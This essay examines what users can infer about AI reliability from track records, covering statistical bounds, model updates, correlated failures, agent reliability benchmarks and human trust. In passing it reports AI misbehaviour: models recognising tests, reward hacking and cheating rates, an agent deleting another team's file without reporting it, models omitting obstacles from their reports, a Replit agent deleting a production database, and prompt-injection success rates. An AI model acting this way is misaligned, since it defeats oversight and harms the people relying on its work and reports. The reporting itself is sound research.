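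Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their message still held, but they objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt in such tests is whether the test equipment is trustworthy and recognises failures correctly. Butler and Finelli also allow for exceptions. If a system receives one input a month in use and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could test it to the airliner standard in 16 days.

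Rare harms from AI systems raise the same difficulty. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, a developer would need 30 million conversations without such a failure.

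### Two hundred correct answers

Most people don't need an assistant to be that reliable. A user who checks 200 answers and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, which is good enough for many purposes.

But suppose that 190 of the questions were everyday ones and 10 were about foreign tax law. The bound for each kind depends only on the number of questions of that kind:

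| Questions | Correct answers | Upper bound on failure rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200 of 200 | 1.5% |
| Everyday | 190 of 190 | 1.6% |
| Foreign tax law | 10 of 10 | 26% |
| A kind the user has never tried | none | no bound |

If the assistant answered a fifth of all questions about foreign tax law incorrectly, the user would still have about an 11% chance of seeing ten correct answers in a row. A user who applies the overall figure of 1.5% to the next tax question is relying on evidence from 190 questions about other things.

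Splitting the record helps only if the user splits it by something that affects how often the system fails. A user who suspects that tax questions are harder can count them separately. But an opaque system's failures may depend on something the user would never think to record, like the spoons in the photographs of chocolate sauce.

The user must also be able to recognise a wrong answer. Bishop and colleagues assume that every failure is detected when they calculate that 4,602 demands without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. If the user spots only half of the assistant's mistakes, the bound doubles to about 3%. If they only read the answers and noticed nothing odd, they cannot calculate a bound, because they do not know what share of mistakes they would have noticed.

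### When the tasks change

A clean record supports predictions only for the same mix of tasks. If harder requests become more common, the overall success rate falls even when the system stays the same, as with the 95% assistant.

Trust can itself cause such a shift, since people give harder work to a system that has done well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including many through its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the agent was working for longer without human intervention. According to the technology news site The Decoder, new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom. The Decoder lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements among the likely reasons for the longer runs.

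A smaller study, *DoubleAgents* (2025), found a similar pattern among people who used an AI system to plan schedules and handle email. Their average comfort with letting it plan rose from about 5 out of 7 to about 6.5, and their ratings of how much they relied on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75. These ratings do not show that participants gave the system harder tasks. But if people delegate harder work after a system succeeds, most of the successes behind their trust will have come from easier tasks than the ones they now delegate.

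IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, lets engineers treat a component as "proven in use" if it has run for long enough without failing. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that nearly 500,000 failure-free hours would support a claim of 100,000 hours between failures with 99% confidence. For the claim to hold, the software must have stayed exactly the same throughout, the operating conditions must match those of the intended use, and someone must have noticed every failure. Few people who use an AI assistant could meet even one of these requirements. According to the chapter, engineers cannot relax the requirements slightly and accept slightly less confidence, because a small change in a program's inputs can produce a large change in its behaviour.

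### When the system changes

Users of a hosted model may not know which version they are testing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers update a model's weights, safety policies and supporting infrastructure while customers keep connecting to the same address. An application built on the model may then become less accurate, refuse requests it used to accept, or produce output that other software cannot read.

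This happened to users of Claude Code in spring 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level from "high" to "medium" on March 4 to reduce delays, and on March 26 it released a caching change that contained a bug. On April 16 it added an instruction to be less wordy, which made the agent's code worse. It had reversed or repaired all three changes by April 20.

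Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), this was because Anthropic's staff were using different builds of the product, the caching bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

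An individual user would have had even less chance of detecting such a drop. A user would need to check about 1,800 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 90% to 87% at the usual 5% significance level, and the provider may have changed the system again by the time the user finished.

Updates that improve a model on average can also make it fail on questions it used to get right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these changes "negative flips". They compared older and newer versions of several small open-weight models. One older version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and its successor chose the howler monkey. On a set of programming problems, the older versions each solved between 43 and 125, and the newer versions failed on 10 to 17 of those, which was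 at least 8% in every pair.

Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would show which answers were at risk of flipping, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two versions' outputs. Some signals helped on some kinds of task, but none was best on all of them. The flips also did not simply occur on the questions that were hardest for the older version. Larger models may flip less often, but users cannot assume that a new version will still get right what the old one got right for them just because it scores higher.

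A provider's past updates offer some evidence about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula to judge a development method by its past products, and the same formula applies here. If all *n* past updates have gone well and the user knows nothing else, the probability that the next will go well is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five good updates, this is 6/7, or 86%. This assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

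### Failures that come together

The basic formula assumes that each task is an independent trial. Some AI tests assume the same about each response, including the one in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026). The assumption makes it easy to extrapolate from a test to long-term use, but it can greatly overstate the evidence of reliability if failures cluster.

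Suppose the user's 200 answers came from 20 conversations of ten questions each, and an assistant that misunderstands the start of a conversation gets everything after it wrong. The user has then seen 20 independent successes, not 200, and the 95% bound on the share of conversations that go wrong is 14%. The truth will usually lie between this case and 200 independent answers, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot, internally codenamed "Sydney", whose behaviour worsened within single sessions.

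Failures can also cluster by task. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), an agent handling airline requests succeeded on 29.6% of single attempts and succeeded in all five attempts on 8% of tasks. If all attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, it would have succeeded in all five on only about 0.2% of tasks. Repeated success on a task the agent is good at is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on others.

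Using several systems to check one another works well if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that each fail once in a million runs and decide by majority vote. If their failures are independent, two or more will fail together in only about 3 runs in 10¹². But programmers make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

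Copies of a single AI model are even less independent, because they share all their weights. A second copy that reviews the first one's work may miss the same mistakes. If a firm uses a thousand copies to do its bookkeeping, a new type of invoice could cause errors in all of them on the same afternoon, whereas it can expect a thousand human bookkeepers to make their mistakes on different days. Pooling many users' records gives a longer count of successes but does not remove this risk.

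### When tests differ from use

Developers can run far more tests than any user, but their tests may not resemble normal use. Williams and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real conversations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

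GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of the records from alignment tests, which look for unwanted goals or rule-breaking, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently in one. But if such reasoning affects what a model does, a developer could run millions of tests and still learn little about its behaviour with users.

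Williams and colleagues propose replaying real conversations up to one of the user's messages and having the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 was much less likely to recognise these replays as tests. Forecasts from the replays of how often a model would misbehave after release were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time.

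The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays used real conversations and the right model, but they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the software that served real users.

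Rates of misbehaviour also changed while a model was in service. For the typical category of misbehaviour, they varied more during one model's service than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. A user's own record comes from real use, so it avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it is much shorter and can go out of date just as quickly.

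### What knowledge of structure adds

Engineers who understand a system's structure can learn more from each test. A bridge that holds a ten-tonne lorry will hold a five-tonne one, so one test with a heavy load also covers lighter loads. Software does not generally behave this smoothly, but if a programmer can see that a payment program treats every amount under £10,000 the same way, a few tests can cover them all. Nobody can point to the part of an opaque network that guarantees such uniform treatment, so success on one amount is weaker evidence about another.

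Structure can also let engineers combine modest claims into a stronger one. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with two channels. Channel A does the normal work and may be very complex. Channel B is simple and has one job, which is to bring the system to a safe state if A fails dangerously. Because B is so simple, engineers may have good reason to think that it contains no faults at all. The probability of a dangerous failure is then at most

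*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*ᴀ × *P*ʙ,

where *P*ᴀ is the probability that A fails, *P*ʙ is the probability that B is imperfect, and *C* is the probability that a common cause defeats both. With *P*ᴀ and *P*ʙ at 1 in 1,000 and *C* at 1 in 100,000, the result is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the whole system to that level with 99% confidence would take more than 400,000 clean demands, whereas about 4,600 would support the claim for A. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from *C*, for example from a misunderstanding of the requirements that affects both channels.

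Bishop and colleagues recount that the software meant to shut down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency originally had to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. They then reviewed the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second means of protection. Later tests under realistic conditions gave high confidence that the software met this looser limit.

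Something similar is possible with an AI agent, even if its model remains opaque. *Reason Less, Verify More* proposes simple checks that block an agent from taking an action its rules forbid. Such a check works on every run it applies to, while repeated trials can only show that the agent usually obeys. The people who write the check must know which action to forbid, but they don't need to foresee why the agent might attempt it. A spending limit, for instance, stops an agent from overspending whether it has misread a price or followed a fraudulent instruction. Such checks are much harder to write for legal advice, because a harmful answer looks like any other.

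## How predictable are the failures of current AI systems?

Suppose two AI agents each fail on one task in ten. One always fails on the same tasks, so its users can learn which ones and do them another way. The other may fail on any task at any time, so its users can learn little beyond the failure rate. Most benchmarks run each task once and report an average score, which would be 90% for both agents. Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University try to measure the difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

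One framework for AI agents takes four aspects of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still succeeds when conditions change a little. Predictability, in the framework's narrow sense, is whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

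Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant, many of which require searching the web and working with files. The researchers used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. It also attempted the tasks with reworded instructions, with data in unfamiliar formats, and with simulated faults such as failed logins. After finishing a task, it rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

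### Failing on the same tasks

To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of runs in which an agent solved a task, *p*, and calculate

(2*p* − 1)².

They then average the result over all tasks. A task that the agent solves in 80% of runs scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never solves it, because the formula measures repeatability, not skill. An agent with 60% accuracy could therefore score 1 by solving the same 60% of tasks every time, or 0.04 by solving every task in three runs out of five.

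With only five runs per task, luck can raise the score. An agent with an even chance of success on every attempt would still get the same result in four or five of the runs on some tasks, and its average score would be about 0.2. The usable scale therefore starts at about 0.2, so a score of 0.5 is closer to the bottom than it looks.

The 15 agents on Princeton University's online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* score between 0.55 and 0.87. The four most accurate agents score above 0.8. The least accurate, which solves 16.7% of tasks, scores 0.80, presumably because it fails most tasks every time. These figures replace lower ones from an early draft, whose formula mistakenly gave zero to any task with mixed results.

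The agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used for the same task could vary widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can approach a task in more ways, so they are more likely to try a different one each time.

High consistency helps most when the same tasks recur. An airline that handles thousands of similar refund requests can test the agent on each type and stop using it for the types it gets wrong. Someone who asks a new question every day learns less, because an agent's consistent failure on one question doesn't show which others it will fail on.

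### Rewording a request

Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents coped well with unfamiliar formats and with faults such as a crashed server, but their sensitivity to wording varied a lot. One might expect the faults to cause more trouble. On the dashboard, the ratio of each agent's accuracy on reworded tasks to its accuracy on the originals ranges from 0.96 down to 0.76. The lowest-scoring agent lost about a quarter of its successes when the same requests were worded differently.

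The losses were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because τ-bench's airline agent has only a few valid actions, so it often takes the same one even after a slight misreading. On GAIA's open-ended questions, a slight misreading can lead to a different web search, and each later step builds on that mistake.

Because results can depend on how a request is worded, a user's track record with a system is weaker evidence of reliability than the number of successes suggests. Someone who has asked for the same kind of help a hundred times has probably used much the same words each time. A colleague who phrases the request differently may get worse results from the same system, and neither would think the task had changed.

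### Confidence that does not show what to check

A system's stated confidence could make up for much of this unpredictability if it were lower when the system was wrong. Researchers judge stated confidence by two measures, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

Confidence calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. To measure it, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

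Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Here are three ways it could report its confidence:

| Confidence reported | Calibration | Discrimination | Checks needed to catch all 100 mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | Perfect | None | 1,000 |
| 60% on right answers, 50% on wrong ones | Poor | Perfect | 100 |
| 100% on right answers, 0% on wrong ones | Perfect | Perfect | 100 |

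Suppose two systems each answer 90% of questions correctly. The first reports 90% confidence in every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. The second reports 60% confidence when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, yet a user who noticed the pattern could find every mistake by checking only the tenth of answers marked 50%.

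Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, had not improved as steadily. On τ-bench, newer models discriminated better than older ones, but most agents' confidence was still no better than chance at identifying the tasks they had failed. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, whose confidence was only modestly useful. On GAIA, most agents had some ability to discriminate, but it had not improved noticeably over time and was worse in some of the latest models.

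The dashboard's discrimination scores, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.54 to 0.75. Even the highest-scoring agent would assign higher confidence to a failed task than to a successful one about a quarter of the time. The most accurate agent, which solved 80.0% of tasks, had a discrimination score of only 0.54.

A single combined score can hide this weakness. Rabanser and colleagues measure overall predictability as 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). In the example above, the system that always reports 90% scores 0.91, while the one that reports 60% and 50% scores only 0.83, although its confidence is far more useful for deciding what to check. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scores 0.81, but would have scored about 0.84 if it had reported 80% every time.

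These findings concern the confidence agents report when asked. Other methods, such as training a separate program to predict failures, might distinguish successes from failures better. Rabanser and colleagues tested self-reports because they are what ordinary users of the leading models can obtain.

### How much has reliability improved?

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily across models spanning 24 months, but overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. They report safety separately so that good average behaviour does not hide rare disasters. Safety improved, with newer models breaking fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

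The apparent size of the reliability gains depends partly on the scale. The least reliable agent on the dashboard scores 0.69 overall and the most reliable scores 0.87, a difference that looks modest beside their accuracy of 16.7% and 74.6%. But measured by distance from a perfect score, the most reliable agent's shortfall is 58% smaller (0.13 against 0.31) and its failure rate is 70% lower, so reliability lags behind accuracy by much less. The flat results on GAIA are harder to explain this way, since they do not depend on comparing two different scales.

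The study also acknowledges several limits. Its two benchmarks cover few of the tasks people give to agents, and the researchers tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. They used another AI model to judge whether agents had broken rules. They turned off deliberate randomness in the models' outputs where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. They also found that agents could sometimes look up GAIA's answers online or find them in a nearby file, and they closed these loopholes for the final version.

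The models are no longer the latest ones either. In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, and its newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The team has also paused adding new models to its main leaderboard, Princeton University's *HAL*. The evidence on more recent models comes from narrower tests.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for mistakes that would surprise people, using 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

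The questions come in families of four close variants, with each family built around a seed question. The researchers kept a seed question only if the task was simple to explain, people could solve it without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure would seem absurd. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 also had to get the seed question wrong at least once in four attempts.

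The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a family of question variants as solved only if the model consistently answered all of them correctly across repeated attempts. By this standard, the five models solved 86% of families on average, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of the five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they did not lack the ability.

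Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower figure therefore need not indicate a separate defect, but it matters to anyone who needs the right answer every time, such as a firm that has automated a process and no longer checks each result.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Users therefore have a rough idea of where to expect failures, and can check answers based on pictures more carefully than answers based on text. But they still can't tell which pictures the model will misread, because a person may find all four variants equally easy while the model fails on one of them. Such a failure is close to what Rathkopf and Heinrichs call a strange error, which is caused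 by a difference that people overlook or consider irrelevant.

The results show that models that can do advanced mathematics still make surprising errors. Someone who has watched a model solve a hard equation would have little reason to check whether it can count mugs, and if it miscounts, they may also doubt many of its other abilities. The results do not show how common such errors are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had already failed, which makes failures more frequent than in an ordinary sample. The share of visual errors also depends on how many of the questions involve images.

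### Records that do not carry over

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, suggests that what users learn about one model's failures often doesn't apply to the next, which makes it harder for them to prepare. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on its work without properly doing the task, or reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

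The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table combines results from the tracker with others that appear in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*:

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
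| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's three models cheated at rates ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%. Even within the Gemini 4 family, Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. OpenAI's two models differed very little, so knowing the developer sometimes helps predict how often a model will cheat. But a user who has tried only one model can't tell whether the developer's other models behave similarly.

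A good result on one kind of test may not carry over to another. Gray Swan also measures prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. These attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against its Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Two tests of cheating can give very different rates for the same model. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, put Claude Opus 5.5's probability of cheating at 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, whereas Gray Swan measured 4.1%. The ranking was more stable than the rates, since Claude Opus 5.5 did well on both tests and Grok did badly on both. Measured rates may also be too low. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats its estimates of cheating as lower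 bounds because the automated monitor may miss some cases.

A new version can also get worse in one respect while staying much the same in others. According to OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A user who had learned to rely on GPT-6 Astra's reports would have had reason to check those of the new models, even though GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model Gray Swan tested.

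### Will better models make this unimportant?

The predictability of failures may soon stop mattering if models become reliable enough. A model that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. Even a model that fails unpredictably may be good enough if it fails on only one task in a thousand. Rabanser and colleagues accept the point about a perfect model but reply that current agents are far from perfect. The best agent they tested failed on a fifth of tasks, so their results cannot show what happens when failures become rare.

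The newer tests come closer to that situation, and their results give the optimists some support. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on its easy questions over six months, and the best models now answer nearly all of them on a single try. GPT-6.2 Astra almost never cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios.

How low a failure rate needs to be depends on how much harm a failure does. The earlier example of the 95% assistant assumed that a check takes one minute and a missed mistake wastes ten, so checking saves time only when the failure rate is above 10%. An assistant that is wrong 3% of the time is well below that, however unpredictable its mistakes are. But agents can make mistakes that do much more damage. An AI assistant from the software company Replit once deleted a production database despite instructions not to. If rebuilding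 a database takes two working weeks, or about 4,800 minutes, a one-minute check saves time on average whenever the failure rate is above 1 in 4,800. A rate of 0.8% would be nearly forty times that threshold.

Small rates also add up. An agent that cheats at 0.8% of opportunities and gets 100 of them in a week has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents get these opportunities many times a day.

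Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think in *New Paper* that agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences would need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999% before their unpredictability stopped mattering. Going from 97% to 99.9% means cutting failures thirtyfold, and reaching 99.999% means cutting them 3,000-fold. They note that agents would be perfectly reliable in three years if recent gains continued in a straight line, but they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. They admit they could be wrong, and the rapid progress on easy questions is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

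That progress has mostly been on failures that someone had already found. Google has invited the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong, and a model that does well on the old questions may do worse on the new ones. A model can therefore have a low failure rate without a low *R*ₜ, the measure that Li, Hays and colleagues use for the chance of meeting a new kind of failure. Gray Swan says that models often learn to cheat in training, when developers reward them for passing a check. Cheating is therefore not simply a lack of ability, and a more capable model could become better at finding ways around the check unless its developers train it differently.

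Even if an agent reached 99.999% reliability, its users could not confirm this from their own experience. By the rule of three, showing it with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 tasks without a failure, and the developer would probably have replaced the model long before any user had run that many.

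## Why do people generalise too far from a failure?

Suppose an AI assistant miscounts the mugs in a photograph. Its user might conclude that it will misread other photographs, that it will also misread contracts, or that a rival company's assistant would do no better. Any of these conclusions could be right, depending on how the assistant's failures relate to one another and to those of other systems, but users of an opaque system usually can't see this. Several experiments suggest that people instead draw on what they know about other people, which can lead them to give up on a useful system or delegate too much to it.

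### How much should one mistake matter?

A strong reaction to a single mistake can be reasonable. Suppose a user thinks a new system is equally likely to fail on 2% of tasks or on 20%, so they expect it to fail on 11%. If it fails on the first task, the expected rate rises to about 18%, because a system with the worse rate was ten times as likely to fail. If it succeeds, the expected rate falls only to about 10%, because both kinds of system succeed on most tasks. After one failure, the user would need to see 12 successes in a row before the expected rate dropped below 11% again.

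The same failure should matter much less after a good record. If the system had first completed 50 tasks without a mistake, the user could be almost certain that it had the better rate, and one failure would leave the estimate at about 2%. Someone who abandons the system at that point has overreacted, at least if these two rates are the only possibilities and the system hasn't changed.

Real users don't hold beliefs this precise, so it is hard to say exactly when they overreact. Many researchers have instead compared how people respond to the same mistake when a person makes it and when a machine does.

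### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. People were especially reluctant to use the algorithm after watching it perform, even when they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers' explanation is that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

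People's reluctance to rely on an algorithm seems to come from seeing it fail rather than from a general dislike of machines. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) describes earlier studies in which people had no preference between a human and an algorithmic adviser when they knew nothing about how well either performed. After seeing bad advice, they reduced their reliance on the algorithm more than on the person. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked participants to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. This fits the earlier findings, because they had not just watched either source fail.

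Aversion to algorithms may lead to worse forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors. The survey can't show that the algorithms caused the difference, because better-run firms may also be quicker to adopt them.

People may judge algorithms more harshly partly because they believe algorithms don't learn. In one study that Longoni and colleagues describe, reliance on an algorithm that could learn fell no further than reliance on a person. The belief is often correct, since a trained model may repeat a mistake that a bookkeeper would make only once. But it only justifies expecting the same mistake in the same circumstances. It gives no reason to expect new mistakes elsewhere or to switch to a human forecaster who makes larger ones.

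### Do people really overreact?

People react more strongly to an algorithm's mistake than to a person's, but they may be judging the algorithm correctly and the person too leniently. To tell whether people overreact to the algorithm, researchers need to compare their reactions with what the evidence supports.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) made this comparison with 240 participants and a simulated AI assistant that checked grammar, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures. Participants faced ten problems of each kind and chose whether to answer each one themselves or let the assistant do it. After each problem, they saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, then estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next problem right.

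Before each kind of task, participants also said how one right or one wrong answer would change their estimate. From this, the researchers worked out how many past results each person's starting belief was worth, *n*₀. After the *t*-th result, a perfectly consistent person would change their estimate by

(outcome − current estimate) / (*n*₀ + *t*),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who starts at 80%, with a belief worth nine past results, should lower their estimate by eight points if the first answer is wrong. On average, participants' estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula required.

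So these participants reacted too little to both successes and failures. This does not contradict algorithm aversion, because someone can underreact to mistakes by both people and machines and still react more to the machine's. But it casts doubt on the idea that people generally overreact when they see a run of results and learn the right answer each time. Outside the laboratory, a user often notices only the most conspicuous failures and has no count of the successes to compare them with.

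### Late mistakes and slow recovery

The timing of a mistake can also affect trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 participants played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each watched an AI system classify 14 images. The system either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, which was serious or minor and came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

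Everyone who saw a mistake saw 13 right answers and one wrong one. If the classifier stayed the same throughout, its record was equally good wherever the mistake fell. Yet Freel and colleagues found that both timing and severity affected trust, and that the order of the outputs could matter especially in "low-risk" settings. It makes sense to care about severity, because a system that makes serious mistakes is worse than one that makes minor ones. A late mistake might matter too if it showed that the system had recently got worse, but one error in 14 images is very weak evidence of that. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit the effect of order by arranging a system's outputs to end with good ones.

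Earlier findings on the timing of failures and the recovery of trust are mixed. According to Freel and colleagues, one study found that people trusted a robot less if it failed at the end of a task than if it failed earlier, while another found that severe errors damaged trust more at the beginning. Explanations did little to repair trust after a social robot's mistake had serious consequences. But in a study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people kept relying on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophic failure. A general rule about how fast trust recovers seems unlikely, since these people were judging different machines and had different things to lose.

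A user who has seen one false answer may still doubt the system after many correct ones. Biswas and colleagues suggest that slow updating could cause this, but it cannot do so alone. In the earlier example, someone who gives every result half its proper weight loses less confidence after the failure and regains it more slowly, so they still need 12 successes to get back to where they started. For distrust to last longer than it should, the person must give failures more weight than successes, or stop seeing successes.

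The second of these can happen to anyone who stops using a system. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) model a firm that learns how good an AI system is only from the tasks it gives the system. If the firm gives it no tasks, the firm can go on believing that the system is useless, however good it is. Overtrust is easier to correct in this respect, because the person keeps using the system and can see at least some of its failures.

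### Failing at something easy

A job applicant who can't add two fractions worries an employer more than one who can't prove a difficult theorem. Dreyfuss and Raux call the reasoning behind this the Ability Model. It assumes that each person has a single level of ability in a subject and each task has a single level of difficulty, and that more able people do better on every task while everyone does worse on harder ones. Failure on an easy task is then stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one, and success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one.

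Suppose half the students in a class are strong and half are weak. Strong students get an easy question wrong 1% of the time, and weak students 20%. On a hard question, strong students are wrong 60% of the time and weak students 90%. A student who gets the easy question wrong has about a 95% chance of being weak, but one who gets the hard question wrong has only a 60% chance.

This reasoning works well for students because questions that are hard for one are usually hard for the others. It goes wrong with an AI system if people assume that it finds the same things hard, which Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. In their model, a person who projects perceives the difficulty of a task for the AI as

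λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI),

where λ runs from 0, for someone who doesn't project at all, to 1, for someone who judges difficulty entirely by human standards.

To test this, they gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests to online participants and to ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version). ChatGPT got 82% right and the average participant 67%. But how hard people found a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it. It failed on about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including the easiest.

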